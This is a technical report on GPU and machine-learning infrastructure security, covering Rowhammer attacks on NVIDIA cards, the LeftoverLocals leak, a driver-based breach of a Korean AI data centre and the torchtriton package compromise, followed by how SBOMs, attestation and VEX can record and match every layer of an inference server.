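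Data-centre cards also handle errors better. The A100 and later server GPUs can confine an uncorrectable error to the program that triggered it, which would make it harder for an attacker to crash other users' work. But according to Lin and colleagues, their ECC still can't reliably catch triple flips. If someone caused enough flips on an A100, ECC alone might not prevent a takeover. Nobody has produced that many flips on an A100, though some news coverage has presented this as a finding about the card.

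### How the manufacturers responded

NVIDIA published its first Rowhammer notice on 9 July 2025, according to a Register report in IUCC's *Nvidia warns its GPUs*. In the notice, NVIDIA acknowledged the attack on an A6000 without ECC and mainly advised users to turn ECC on. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* adds that some Hopper and Blackwell cards have always-on ECC inside the memory chips.

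The response to GPUBreach was fairly muted. BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer* reports that NVIDIA said it might update the notice and that Google paid the researchers a $600 bounty. It also says that owners of consumer cards without ECC had no defence.

NVIDIA issued a second notice on 21 August 2026, four days before the GPUThor paper came out. According to OSG's (2026) summary, NVIDIA advises owners to combine ECC with the IOMMU, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and review who shares each GPU. It recommends its data-centre products for greater assurance. NVIDIA no longer treats ECC as a complete defence, and it warns that a driver update alone does not fully solve the problem.

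NVIDIA also says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the takeover of the host. The evidence better supports "limit", because GPUThor's triple-flip attack worked with the IOMMU on. But the team found only one suitable triple flip on the A6000, compared with 26 suitable double flips, so turning the IOMMU on removes most of the attacker's opportunities.

AMD's *GPUHammer* (2025), published eight months before GPUThor, lists the company's cards that support GDDR6 and says that ECC will help protect them. The published attacks are all on NVIDIA hardware, so the list doesn't mean that AMD's cards are vulnerable.

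Software can reduce the danger without repairing the memory. The GPUBreach paper suggests that NVIDIA's driver check everything it receives from the GPU and store page tables away from users' data. Stopping the bit flips probably requires new memory chips or memory controllers. Owners of existing cards can turn on the available protections, keep untrusted programs off the machine, or replace the card.

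### LeftoverLocals

Attackers have also obtained other people's data from GPU memory without flipping any bits. Some GPUs did not clear memory between users, so a program could read data left by the previous one. In 2014, researchers used this kind of leak to recover web pages from GPUs.

LeftoverLocals, disclosed in January 2024 by Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits, is a flaw that could let an attacker sharing a GPU reconstruct a language model's answers to another user. The attacker read values left over in local memory, a small, fast area on the GPU that groups of threads use as a workspace. The flaw, CVE-2023-4969, affected some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. The researchers did not find it on NVIDIA GPUs.

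Manufacturers could fix this flaw in software on many existing devices, unlike Rowhammer, but they did so unevenly. Apple fixed it in its then-new M3 and A17 chips, but some older devices were still exposed when the flaw was disclosed. Qualcomm released a firmware patch for some of its products. AMD announced an operating mode that clears the memory between programs, but left it off by default because it reduces speed. An AMD server with the right driver could therefore still leak data if nobody had turned the mode on.

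### Why an audit finds nothing wrong

GPUBreach changed the copy of cuBLAS in GPU memory but not the file on disk. During the attack, pip would still report the correct version of `nvidia-cublas-cu12`, the file's hash would match NVIDIA's release, and an SBOM would be accurate. Restarting the program should load a clean copy of the library, which would end the sabotage but also destroy the evidence.

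According to OSG, GPUThor has no CVE, so it can't be looked up that way either, and no driver version makes a card safe from it. By contrast, part of GPUBreach exploits missing checks in the driver, which NVIDIA can fix in a new release and publish an advisory for.

Two servers with identical packages, drivers and firmware versions can differ in their exposure if one has ECC on and the other has it off, so an inventory has to record the ECC setting separately. Administrators can read it with `nvidia-smi` or through the server's BMC. Cloud customers may be unable to change it.

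The exact card model also matters. Lin and colleagues found bit flips on the RTX A6000 but not on the newer, similarly named RTX 6000 Ada or on the A10, although all three use GDDR6 and the A10 shares the A6000's Ampere architecture. OSG advises its members to list their GPU models and memory types, and to begin with GDDR6 cards that several people share. Such a list can show which machines to check first, but cards outside the confirmed four may just not have been attacked successfully yet.

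Error records can reveal an attack in progress. A sudden rise in corrected errors, or a card that repeatedly replaces faulty rows with spare ones, may mean that somebody is hammering the memory. However, a triple flip may not trigger a row replacement, and the count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand. Ordinary hardware faults also cause errors, so an administrator would have to find out which programs were running at the time.

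## Reported break-ins through drivers and low-level packages

In December 2026 the South Korean company NHN Cloud announced that somebody had broken into the country's National AI Data Center, in Gwangju, through flaws in NVIDIA's GPU driver. Confirmed attacks of this kind on data centres are rare. Phone GPU drivers have a longer record of real attacks. In 2022 an attacker reached PyTorch users by publishing a malicious package under the name of a GPU compiler, without exploiting a memory error.

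### The break-in at Gwangju

The centre opened in October 2023 under a government programme to build up the country's AI industry. About 200 institutions and commercial clients use it, according to *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center* (Faisal, 2026). Korea JoongAng Daily's *NHN Cloud sells out GPU resources, unveils AI brand 'FactoryX'*, published before the break-in, describes its hardware as a mix of NVIDIA H100 GPUs and Korean-made AI chips.

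*NHN클라우드 광주 데이터센터 해킹…“피해 규모 조사 중”* (이, 2026), in the newspaper Herald Business, is the Korean press's fullest account of NHN Cloud's notice. The first attempt came at about 5:25 a.m. on 29 November. The attacker exploited a flaw in the NVIDIA driver to get into a container in the Gwangju data centre. NHN Cloud later found traces showing that some customers' virtual machines on a compromised hypervisor had communicated with the outside. It had not confirmed any leak of personal data.

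KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* reports that NHN Cloud confirmed the breach on 5 December and published its notice the next day, and that it found malicious code on some of its hypervisors. The company blocked the attacker's addresses, isolated the machines used in the attack, installed patches, replaced credentials and reported the incident to the Korea Internet and Security Agency. ThreatRoundup, summarising a report by the news site BleepingComputer, says that NHN Cloud disabled the programming interface of a compromised management tool and restored access to its interfaces on 7 December. The first recorded attempt was on 29 November, but the company was still trying to establish when the attacker got in.

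The accounts differ on some details. 钛媒体's *英伟达GPU被曝存在漏洞*, a Chinese news item credited to the state broadcaster CCTV, says the attacker used the driver flaws to enter the hypervisor and doesn't mention a container. Faisal writes that the attack exposed the content of services on customers' machines. The other reports don't include this claim, so NHN Cloud needs to confirm it.

NHN Cloud has not published a CVE number, the driver version, the privileges the attacker needed or the number of customers affected. NEXO CAUSAL's *NHN Cloud confirma invasão de hipervisor na Coreia do Sul* (2026), published on 9 December, still described the flaws as unknown. Some coverage mentions five high-severity flaws from NVIDIA's September bulletin, but only as background. NVIDIA announced a new Linux driver flaw on 7 December, the day after the notice, but the coverage does not connect it to the break-in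 either. KBY Technologies notes that NHN Cloud did not link the attack to the earlier flaws in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit.

### From the container to the hypervisor

The route between these two steps is the most important missing fact, because it determines which component failed. At least three routes fit the published account.

The container may have run directly on the server's main operating system. Linux can act as a hypervisor, so containers and virtual machines can share one server and one kernel. A driver flaw that gave the attacker control of that kernel would also have given them control of the virtual machines. KBY Technologies considers a route through the shared kernel plausible but stresses that its sources contain no report of it.

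The container may instead have been inside a virtual machine with its own copy of the driver. The driver flaw would then have compromised only that virtual machine, and the attacker would have needed something else to escape it, such as a flaw in the hypervisor or in the software that divides a GPU between virtual machines.

The attacker may also have used stolen credentials. NHN Cloud revoked privileges that it believed had leaked, and an administrator's login for the management tool might have given the attacker access to many hypervisors without exploiting any further flaw. But the attacker could equally have compromised the tool after reaching a hypervisor.

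To prevent all three, an operator would need to update the host's driver (the component named in the headlines), update the hypervisor and limit what the operator's management tools can do.

### What an audit could have found beforehand

If a customer at Gwangju had audited its own software on 28 November, its list of Python packages would have included PyTorch and perhaps cuBLAS but not the kernel driver. If the customer rented a container, it could probably have run `nvidia-smi` to read the host's driver version and compared it with NVIDIA's bulletins. It could not have updated the driver, but it could have complained or moved its work elsewhere.

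A customer with its own virtual machine and GPU would have seen only the driver inside that machine. Even if the customer kept that driver fully up to date, the hypervisor underneath could have been compromised, because the attacker may have entered through someone else's container.

| Information | Customer with a container | Customer with a virtual machine | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages in the customer's own software | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
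| Driver on the host | Usually, with `nvidia-smi` | No | Yes |
| Driver inside the virtual machine | Does not apply | Yes | Only if it supplies the system image |
| Hypervisor version | No | No | Yes |
| Who can start containers on the host | No | No | Yes |
| Management tools that can control the host | No | No | Yes |

The operator could therefore have learned far more than any customer, but how much this would have helped depends on whether NVIDIA had already published an advisory for the flaw. If it had, a list of hosts and the driver versions running on them, not only those on disk, would have shown which machines lacked the fix. For a flaw in the September bulletin, NHN Cloud would have had 60 days between the announcement and the first recorded attempt. If there was no advisory yet, a version check would not have identified the vulnerable machines.

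NHN Cloud says it installed patches after the attack. This might mean that a fix for the driver already existed, but the company hasn't said what the patches were for. Updating means taking machines out of use, and Korea JoongAng Daily quotes the company's chief executive, Kim Dong-hoon, as saying that all its GPUs were running at full capacity. That leaves little spare hardware to move customers onto during an update, although no report says that NHN Cloud had delayed one.

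Even without an advisory, an operator could have used its own records to decide which machines to protect first. KBY Technologies recommends listing who can start containers on each GPU host, updating shared hosts first and restricting the outside addresses that GPU machines can contact. An operator can restrict those addresses without knowing the flaw, and doing so might have blocked or exposed the traffic that NHN Cloud found. Customers can't inspect the host, so KBY Technologies suggests asking the provider in writing how it isolates tenants from the driver and how quickly it installs patches.

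After the break-in, NHN Cloud published two outside addresses and asked customers to search their network logs for them. ThreatRoundup advises anyone who finds a match to treat the passwords and keys on that machine as stolen. KBY Technologies cautions that a match doesn't prove theft and that the attacker may have used other addresses too.

### Exploited flaws in phone GPU drivers

Attackers have been exploiting GPU drivers on Android phones for years. By mid-2025 the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities included more than a dozen flaws in the drivers for Arm's Mali and Qualcomm's Adreno GPUs. The table gives five examples.

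| Flaw | GPU | Class of flaw | Exploitation made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2021-28664 | Mali | Writing to read-only memory | May 2021 |
| CVE-2022-22706 | Mali | Writing to read-only memory | March 2023 |
| CVE-2023-4211 | Mali | Use-after-free | October 2023 |
| CVE-2023-33107 | Adreno | Integer overflow | October 2023 |
| CVE-2025-21479 | Adreno | Missing permission check | June 2025 |

Phone apps run in a sandbox, which blocks access to most of the operating system. But nearly every app draws on the screen, so Android lets ordinary apps send requests to the GPU driver. An attacker who already controls an app or a browser process can use a driver flaw to reach the kernel. Phones use only a few families of GPU, so one flaw can affect many phone models from different manufacturers.

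Google's Threat Analysis Group, which tracks government-backed hackers and spyware companies, described such an attack in March 2023. The attackers texted links to people in the United Arab Emirates who used Samsung's web browser, and the linked page used flaws in the browser to run code on the phone. The attack then used CVE-2022-22706 to gain control of the kernel and install spyware. Arm had fixed that flaw in January 2022, but Samsung's phones still didn't have the fix when Google found the attack in December.

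Much of this applies to data centres. NVIDIA's Linux driver is just as accessible to ordinary programs and has had similar flaws. The one from 7 December 2026 involves writing to read-only memory, as two of the Mali flaws did. An attacker on a rented GPU server may have an easier start than one attacking a phone, because a cloud customer can run programs immediately, whereas the spyware needed several browser flaws before it could run code that could reach the driver.

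Reported attacks on phone GPU drivers are a poor guide to how often such attacks happen in data centres. Mali, Adreno and NVIDIA drivers contain different code, so an exploit for one will not work on another. Buyers of phone spyware want to follow particular people and will pay a lot to do so, while someone attacking a GPU cloud may want model weights, customer data or free computing time, which a stolen password might provide more easily. Google also has specialist teams that look for phone attacks, and civil society groups examine the phones of journalists and activists, but cloud customers can't hand over the host server for a similar examination.

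Much of the delay in the Samsung case arose because the update had to go through the phone's manufacturer. A cloud provider can install NVIDIA's driver directly, without waiting for another company to build the update, though it still has to schedule the work.

### The malicious torchtriton package

In December 2022 an attacker reached PyTorch users through a dependency installed by pip. PyTorch's nightly builds, which are automatic daily versions for testing new features, required `torchtriton`, a package containing a version of the GPU compiler Triton. PyTorch published `torchtriton` on its own package index but had not registered the name on PyPI.

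Somebody uploaded a malicious package to PyPI under that name. Under PyTorch's installation instructions, pip searched both indexes and selected the copy on PyPI. Anyone who used pip to install the nightly build on Linux between 25 and 30 December could have received the malicious package. PyTorch's stable releases were not affected.

According to PyTorch's announcement, the package contained a program that collected environment variables, SSH keys (used to log in to other computers) and up to 1,000 other files from the user's home directory, and sent them to an outside server. The program ran only when the user's code imported Triton, which PyTorch did not do by default at the time, so some people who installed the package probably lost nothing. The apparent attacker called the incident research and said they had deleted the data, but the victims could not check this.

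An accidental flaw like the one in LAPACK does no harm until an attacker finds a way to trigger it, and many users will never be affected. With `torchtriton`, the attacker wrote the harmful code and gave it a way to run. Installing a fixed version of OpenBLAS removes the LAPACK flaw, but uninstalling `torchtriton` doesn't recover a stolen key, so affected users also had to replace their keys and passwords.

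This package would have passed a dependency audit for a different reason than a vendored library would. pip had recorded `torchtriton` as installed, so an audit would have listed it. But the name didn't show which index the package had come from, and until PyTorch's announcement there was no published warning to check it against. A developer who had recorded the genuine file's hash could have set pip to reject any other file, though this is awkward with nightly builds because the files change every day.

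PyTorch removed the nightly builds that depended on `torchtriton` and renamed the dependency `pytorch-triton`. It also uploaded a placeholder to PyPI under the new name so that nobody else could take it. This fixed the problem for that package only. Any organisation that combines a private index with PyPI can have the same problem if it leaves a private package name unregistered on PyPI, and updating the driver or the numerical libraries does not prevent it.

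### How often attackers exploit known flaws

Attackers are known to exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, according to the security company VulnCheck. That share stayed roughly constant in 2026 even as the number of recorded flaws more than doubled. If the same rate applied to the 98 driver flaws in NVIDIA's September bulletin, attackers would be expected to exploit one or two of them. The chance that they would exploit at least one is 1 − 0.986^98, or about 75%, assuming that each flaw is exploited independently of the others.

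That calculation is only a starting point, because 1.4% is an average over very different kinds of software. Attackers favour products they can reach over the internet, such as firewalls and web servers, and they can use a driver flaw only if they are already running code on the machine. This suggests a lower rate for NVIDIA's driver, but the record on phones and the number of shared GPU servers suggest a higher one. Exploitation of one flaw in a driver is also unlikely to be independent of exploitation of the others, since an attacker with a working exploit has less reason to develop a second.

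The known cases almost certainly understate the number of attacks on drivers and firmware. Counts of exploited flaws usually go by CVE number, so they miss attacks where the flaw is not named, as in NHN Cloud's announcement. Few organisations collect detailed logs from GPU drivers or management controllers, and a failed attack may look like a crash from faulty hardware. Restarting a server can also erase evidence in its memory. A provider that finds an intrusion may tell only the affected customers and the authorities.

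Poor monitoring can hide attacks, but it isn't evidence that many happened. If defenders notice one in ten attacks on GPU drivers, a series of ten attacks would go unnoticed about 35% of the time. A year without reports could therefore easily have had several attacks, or none. To tell which, investigators would need other evidence, such as exploits for sale, unexplained changes on GPU hosts or a systematic search of servers that nobody suspected.

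There are also reasons to expect fairly few such break-ins. An exploit for a kernel driver takes skill to develop and may work on only some versions, and attackers often don't need one because they can get into cloud accounts with stolen passwords or through badly configured services. The strongest motive for using one is probably to cross from one tenant to another on a shared server, where a stolen password for a single account would not be enough.

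## What an inventory covering every layer must record

A complete inventory of a machine learning server combines lists from several parties, because no single organisation can list everything on it. A package's developers know which libraries they compiled into a wheel, but only the server's operator can read all the driver and firmware versions and check which protections are on. Each entry needs enough detail for software to match it to the right advisory.

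### SBOMs inside Python wheels

PEP 770 gives package developers a standard place to list a wheel's contents. The build tool writes one or more SBOM files into a folder called `sboms` in the wheel's metadata directory. pip copies that folder when it installs the package, so a scanner can later read the list from the installed package. The PEP uses a folder instead of a new metadata field because PyPI, the build tools and pip would all have had to add support for a new field before anyone could use it.

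The standard recommends that every component have a name, a version and at least one identifier, such as a package URL. The SBOM should also record how the components are related, for example that Pillow contains libwebp. Scanners may ignore a component that has no such link to the main package.

Syft and other scanners normally miss the libraries bundled with Pillow. As a test, Larson rebuilt Pillow with a development version of auditwheel that writes an SBOM, and Syft then found all of them. Syft could already read SBOMs inside wheels, so only the build tool had to change.

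The new entries have the type `rpm`, AlmaLinux's package format, because auditwheel copied the libraries from an AlmaLinux system. In the forum thread *SBOMs for Python packages project*, a Python packaging maintainer asked whether this was wrong, since the copies in the wheel no longer get AlmaLinux's updates. Larson replied that the scanner needs the AlmaLinux identifier to find the right vulnerability data. However, an administrator who responds to an advisory by updating AlmaLinux's package will not repair the copy in the wheel.

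Larson wrote a small tool that finds each library's origin by looking up which package installed a given file in the build machine's package manager. In the example in PyPI's *whichprovides*, the file `libssl3.so` on an Ubuntu machine belongs to `libnss3`, the package for Mozilla's encryption library, NSS. Someone going by the file name would probably have guessed OpenSSL.

This method fails if the developers compiled the library themselves, because the package manager has no record of it. The tool maturin, which builds Python packages written in Rust, has its own version of auditwheel's feature. According to its source code, it omits unidentified libraries from the SBOM, and writes no SBOM if it can't identify any. A wheel without an SBOM may therefore contain no bundled libraries or several unidentified ones. PEP 770 recommends the better approach of listing unidentified files as "known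 unknowns".

By December 2025, 332 projects on PyPI included SBOMs in their wheels. Among them were numba, which compiles numerical Python functions, and faiss-cpu, which searches large collections of vectors. Even if all 332 were among the 1,878 packages in which Alexopoulos and colleagues found vendored libraries, they would make up only 18%. The share should grow without much effort from developers. Larson reports in *PEP 770 was accepted in April, what's happened since?* that auditwheel, the manylinux images and cibuildwheel have all adopted the standard. But many projects pin an old version of cibuildwheel and will get the feature late. auditwheel also handles only Linux wheels, and developers use delocate to copy libraries into macOS wheels and delvewheel for Windows ones.

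Some projects write their own SBOMs. Version 12.3.0 of Pillow (2026) includes one that the developers' own script generated during the build. Such a script can list libraries that the developers compiled from source, since they know which versions they used.

### NumPy, SciPy and PyTorch

auditwheel's automatic SBOM is likely to miss the most important library in NumPy's and SciPy's wheels. Both projects get OpenBLAS from special packages on PyPI, which PyPI's *Provides OpenBLAS for python packaging* describes as intended for copying into NumPy and SciPy wheels. Because pip installs these packages on the build machine, the operating system's package manager can't identify the OpenBLAS file.

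NumPy's developers would have to add the entry themselves. In 2025, NumPy developers proposed including software bills of materials (SBOMs) as part of a wider plan to secure their releases. NumPy's release instructions (2025) list this as a goal that "is not implemented", and a later copy has the same wording.

SciPy has a similar gap, and Larson used it as the example of a package that needs SBOM data from three sources. Its developers can list the outside code they have copied into the source repository, the build system can list what it compiles, and auditwheel can list the files it adds at the end. PEP 770 allows several SBOMs in one wheel so that each source can write its own file without overwriting the others.

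PyTorch's oneMKL and `third_party` code are harder to list automatically, because auditwheel has no separate library files to identify. A script could export the pinned `third_party` revisions from PyTorch's repository into an SBOM, but it would also have to determine which parts of each project ended up in the wheel.

Users usually can't replace a vulnerable bundled library themselves. According to pypackaging-native, NumPy and SciPy have separate copies of OpenBLAS, which may be different versions, and users can't switch to another BLAS library at run time. An inventory therefore needs an OpenBLAS entry for each package that contains it, naming the project that can update that copy.

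### Identifying the exact binary

A package name and version can refer to many different files. PyPI's page for NumPy 2.5.5 lists 65 wheels for different systems, processors and versions of Python. For Apple's own processors, one wheel for macOS 11 is 10.9 MB and its counterpart for macOS 14 is 5.6 MB. The smaller one does not contain OpenBLAS because it uses Apple's linear algebra library, which comes with macOS. An OpenBLAS flaw could therefore affect one copy of NumPy 2.5.5 and not another, so Larson advises users to rely only on the SBOM from the wheel they installed.

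A content hash identifies the exact file. SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 64 hexadecimal digits, and changing a single bit of the file gives a different result. Nobody knows a practical way to create two files with the same SHA-256 hash. PyPI publishes this hash for every wheel. pip unpacks the wheel during installation, so an auditor would normally take the wheel's hash from a lock file, where developers record the exact files their program uses.

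A hash can show that two servers have the same file, but vulnerability databases rarely use hashes. To find advisories for a library from a Linux distribution, the inventory also needs the distribution's exact revision. Larson's tool records the Ubuntu library above as `pkg:deb/ubuntu/libnss3@2:3.98-0ubuntu0.22.04.2`. The upstream version is 3.98, and `0ubuntu0.22.04.2` identifies Ubuntu's build, and therefore which backported fixes the library contains.

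Fedora and Red Hat use PEP 770 to provide this information for their own Python packages. A Fedora build script creates an identifier that includes the distribution's name. A scanner can then check Fedora's advisories for a Python package Fedora built and avoid a false alarm about a flaw Fedora has already fixed. This would also have prevented the warning about Babel on Ubuntu if Ubuntu had used the same approach and the scanner had read the SBOM.

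The last part of a binary's identity is its build provenance, a signed statement that connects its hash to a source and a build. According to deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*, a full statement gives the source repository, the exact revision, the build process and the date it entered a public log. PyPI calls these statements attestations, although they describe packages, not the state of a machine. Their signing keys are short-lived and tied to an identity such as a project's GitHub account, which, according to Trail of Bits' *Are we PEP 740 yet?*, makes theft less likely.

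NumPy 2.5.5 has a simple provenance statement, in which PyPI confirms that a file with a particular hash came from a named publisher. PyPI verified NumPy's signatures on 15 November 2026. PyTorch 2.15.0 has a hash for each wheel but no provenance statement, so an auditor can check that a server has the same PyTorch file as PyPI but can't use PyPI to verify which build produced it.

Provenance does not show that a file is safe. In December 2024 attackers took over the build process of Ultralytics, a computer vision package, so their first malicious releases had valid provenance statements. They later used a stolen access token to upload more releases without these statements, and the missing statements helped investigators work out how the attack had happened.

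A stronger check is to rebuild the package from the same source and compare the hashes. This requires a reproducible build, one that gives an identical file every time. NumPy's developers have made reproducible builds a long-term goal and already pin their dependencies and build tools, but GitHub may change the systems on which they build the wheels.

### Software and settings on the host

PEP 770 covers only the software inside a package. A wheel's developers can't know which driver each user will have, although they can require a minimum. PyTorch's developers warned in *torch 2.11.0* that the default wheels had moved to CUDA 13.0 and might fail on machines with drivers made for CUDA 12. A working installation shows that the driver is compatible, but the driver may still lack months of security fixes.

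A second list therefore has to come from the running host. It should include the driver in use (which can differ from the one on disk), the Container Toolkit, the operating system kernel, any hypervisor and the firmware. It should also include the exact GPU model, the memory type and whether ECC and the IOMMU are on, because a Rowhammer attack can depend on all of these. Each reading needs a time and a source. A driver version from `nvidia-smi` is better evidence of what is running than a line in an installation script.

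The inventory also has to record which containers ran on which hosts, and when. Suppose an operator learns in December that attackers were exploiting a driver flaw in November. The current list of drivers shows which machines still need an update, but the operator needs this history to find out which customers were using a vulnerable machine in November.

### GPU attestation

An attacker who controls the operating system can make `nvidia-smi` print any version number. Attestation instead gives the auditor a report signed by the GPU. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have supported attestation since the Hopper generation, mainly for confidential computing, which is meant to protect a customer's data even from the cloud provider.

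NVIDIA puts a unique private key in each GPU during manufacturing and issues a certificate for the matching public key. When the GPU starts, it computes hashes, called measurements, of its firmware and parts of its configuration. A program called a verifier then requests a report and sends the GPU a random number to include in it. The GPU returns the measurements, the version numbers and the random number, signed with a key that the verifier can trace to NVIDIA's certificate.

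The verifier first checks the certificate and the signature. It then checks the random number, so that an attacker can't reuse an old genuine report. Finally, it gets NVIDIA's signed reference values for the reported versions and compares them with the measurements. If the reference value for one piece of firmware begins with `7c41` and the GPU's measurement begins with `9be0`, the verifier rejects the report, even if the version number looks right.

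The auditor has to trust NVIDIA to protect its keys, build the hardware correctly and publish accurate reference values. The auditor also has to trust whoever runs the verifier. Customers can run it themselves or use NVIDIA's online service, but those who see only a "passed" message from the cloud provider have to trust the provider too.

The GPU's measurements do not establish which driver code is running on the CPU, so a customer also needs a separate report from the Intel or AMD processor, covering the virtual machine that contains the driver. This adds another company to trust and another set of keys to protect. The TEE.fail attack, published in October 2025, extracted such keys from Intel and AMD processors with equipment attached to the server's memory. The attack requires physical access, which a dishonest cloud provider would have.

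A successful attestation check, like a valid firmware signature, doesn't rule out known flaws, so the auditor still has to look up the firmware's version. The attestation report leaves out the Python packages, cuBLAS, the BMC and the network card. It describes the firmware the GPU loaded, so it would not reveal a later change to a program in GPU memory, such as GPUBreach's change to cuBLAS. The RTX A6000, the card in most of the Rowhammer attacks, does not support this kind of attestation.

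### CycloneDX and SPDX

Most SBOMs use either CycloneDX, from the software security foundation OWASP, or SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. SPDX began as a way to record software licences. PEP 770 accepts either format because Larson did not expect the industry to settle on one soon. The table compares how recent versions of the two formats represent the parts of a machine learning server.

| Item | CycloneDX 1.7 | SPDX 3.0 |
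|---|---|---|
| Numerical library | Component of type "library" | Package with the purpose "library" |
| Kernel driver | Type "device-driver" | Purpose "deviceDriver" |
| Firmware | Type "firmware" | Purpose "firmware" |
| GPU or circuit board | Type "device" | Purpose "device" |
| Trained model | Type "machine-learning-model", with an optional model card | AI package, with fields for training and performance |
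| Training data | Type "data" | Dataset package |
| ECC or IOMMU setting | Custom name and value | Annotation or custom extension |

Either format can hold nearly everything in the inventory. Both handle settings least well, because each organisation has to invent its own names for them and an ordinary scanner will ignore them.

Many tools still write older versions of the SBOM formats. maturin's SBOMs use CycloneDX 1.4, which has types for firmware and devices but not for drivers or models. An SBOM from OpenEmbedded (2025), a system for building Linux for embedded devices, uses the SPDX 2 layout. It covers a NumPy package in software that AMD distributes, and gives checksums for individual files. The checksums help an auditor confirm which binaries are present, but aren't enough on their own to find an advisory.

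Package URLs work well as identifiers for PyPI and Linux packages, but no equivalent is widely used for a GPU's vBIOS or a server's BMC firmware. An auditor can label an inventory entry as firmware and still have no name for it that will match a record in a vulnerability database.

A CycloneDX file can also record when in the software's life its information was collected. Pillow's SBOM is marked "build", and a list from a running server could use "operations". An auditor who combines the two should keep the labels, so nobody mistakes the driver on a developer's build machine for the one on the server.

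### Matching the inventory to advisories

CSAF, the format NVIDIA has chosen for its machine-readable bulletins, lists the products and versions that each flaw affects and the versions that fix it. A scanner can automatically compare a bulletin with an inventory if both use the same product names.

A supplier can also publish a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement, which lists a product as affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation for a particular flaw. A supplier that lists a product as not affected should give a reason, such as that the product does not contain the flawed code, never runs it, or prevents an attacker from controlling its input.

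The LAPACK flaw CVE-2021-4048 shows how VEX statements could help. An accurate inventory from late 2021 would have listed the vulnerable OpenBLAS in both NumPy and SciPy, and a scanner would have warned about both. NumPy's developers could have issued a VEX statement that NumPy's eigenvector function never calls the flawed LAPACK code. SciPy's developers would probably have had to list version 1.7.2 as affected. Users could then have acted on the SciPy warning without having to investigate the NumPy one.

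Larson suggests a package's SBOM could link to its VEX statements, and says developers of scanning tools were considering support for this. The approach depends on suppliers doing the analysis. For oneMKL, Intel knows which function had the flaw and PyTorch's developers know which functions they use, so they might have to write a statement together.

Red Hat has published VEX files for its products since 2024. Machine-readable information from the GPU makers is less complete:

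| Company | Machine-readable advisories | Main gap for a machine learning inventory |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | CSAF, announced for October 2026 onwards | Bulletins may use product names that differ from the PyPI packages |
| Intel | CSAF files on GitHub, alongside its web pages | Advisories for oneMKL do not cover copies inside other companies' packages |
| AMD | Official CVE records, alongside its web pages | Firmware fixes often reach customers under the server maker's version numbers |

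All three companies assign CVE numbers for their own products and write the official records, so every CVE they announce has some structured data. But the version field in a structured record can still be hard for software to compare, as it is in NVIDIA's driver records.

An organisation should test whether the matching works before relying on it. Larson, in *Phantom Dependencies*, recommends starting with the SBOM and checking it by hand for missing packages and identifiers, and using pip-audit only for programs written purely in Python. The organisation should then change one version in a copy of the SBOM to a release with a known flaw and scan it again. If no warning appears, the scanner probably lacks data for that type of component. An operator could test the driver the same way by entering a version from before the September 2026 bulletin, which lists 98 driver flaws. A scanner that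 reports none of them is not checking the driver.

### A full record for an inference server

Suppose a customer uses a cloud provider's DGX H100 to serve a language model. The customer's container has PyTorch 2.15.0, NumPy 2.5.5 and the free-threaded version of Python 3.15, which can run several threads of Python code at once. The firmware is NVIDIA's July 2026 release, and the driver is 620.70.10, which includes the December 2026 fix for the H100's product family. In the table, "Missing" marks information that nobody could fill in today from public sources. Hashes are shortened to their first eight digits.

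| Layer | Component and identifier | Source of the version | Advisory feed | Who can update it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | `pkg:pypi/torch@2.15.0`, hash `9024cbf3` | Lock file | OSV | Customer |
| Library inside PyTorch | oneMKL. Missing: identifier for the exact static copy | PyTorch's printed configuration | Intel. Missing: statement on whether PyTorch's copy is affected | PyTorch's developers |
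| Array package | `pkg:pypi/numpy@2.5.5`, hash `b6e30929` | Lock file | OSV | Customer |
| Library inside NumPy | OpenBLAS, from NumPy's wheel | NumPy's printed configuration | OSV, under OpenBLAS. Missing: link to the NumPy package | NumPy's developers |
| GPU libraries | `pkg:pypi/nvidia-cudnn-cu13@9.26.0.51`, `nvidia-cublas` and others | pip | NVIDIA. Missing: dependable link from product names to PyPI packages | Customer, within PyTorch's limits |
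| Container image | Image hash and the package URL of each Linux package | Image's package list | Linux distribution | Customer |
| Container Toolkit | Version and package revision | Host's package list | NVIDIA | Provider |
| Driver, `libcuda.so` and GSP firmware | NVIDIA driver 620.70.10. Missing: standard identifier that includes the branch and card family | `nvidia-smi` | NVIDIA | Provider |
| GPU boot firmware | vBIOS 96.00.DA.00.0C | `nvidia-smi` or BMC | NVIDIA. Missing: machine-readable link to the version numbers in advisories | Provider |
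| Server boot firmware | UEFI 1.8.0 | BMC | NVIDIA | Provider |
| Management controller | BMC 26.06.24. Missing: full list of other companies' code inside it | BMC | NVIDIA, and the makers of any code inside it | Provider |
| Network card | Model and firmware version | BMC or the card maker's tool | Card maker | Provider |
| Hardware and settings | H100 with HBM, ECC state, IOMMU state | `nvidia-smi` and operating system | NVIDIA's Rowhammer notices. Missing: CVE to look up | Provider |

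pip-audit would look up three of these 13 rows: PyTorch, NumPy and the GPU libraries. It might miss a flaw even in those three, if the advisory used a product name that is not on PyPI.

The GPU libraries show why the versions have to come from the installation. PyTorch pins version 9.26.0.51 of cuDNN directly, but pins cuBLAS only through version 13.2.2 of `cuda-toolkit`. cuBLAS has its own numbering (one release on PyPI is 13.4.1.1), so an auditor who copied the toolkit's number into the cuBLAS row would record the wrong product's version.

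The customer can update the components in four rows, the package developers those in two, and the provider those in seven. The customer can't read the BMC or UEFI versions from inside the container, so the provider would have to share its part of the inventory or give some other assurance.

Suppliers could fill most of these gaps by publishing information they already have. NVIDIA knows which PyPI packages contain each library and which vBIOS belongs to each firmware package, and the BMC's developers know what they compiled into it. The Rowhammer row is different because no software version makes the memory safe, and a person has to judge the settings and the GPU model together.

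### Noise and false alarms

Critics of inventories can point out that a longer list of components produces more warnings, many of them wrong. *Impacts of Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) Generation on Vulnerability Detection* found that the number of flaws reported for the same container image also varied widely depending on how the SBOM was made. The study covered 2,313 images. It used two generators (Syft and Trivy) and two formats (CycloneDX and SPDX) to make four sets of SBOMs, then checked them with three analysis tools.

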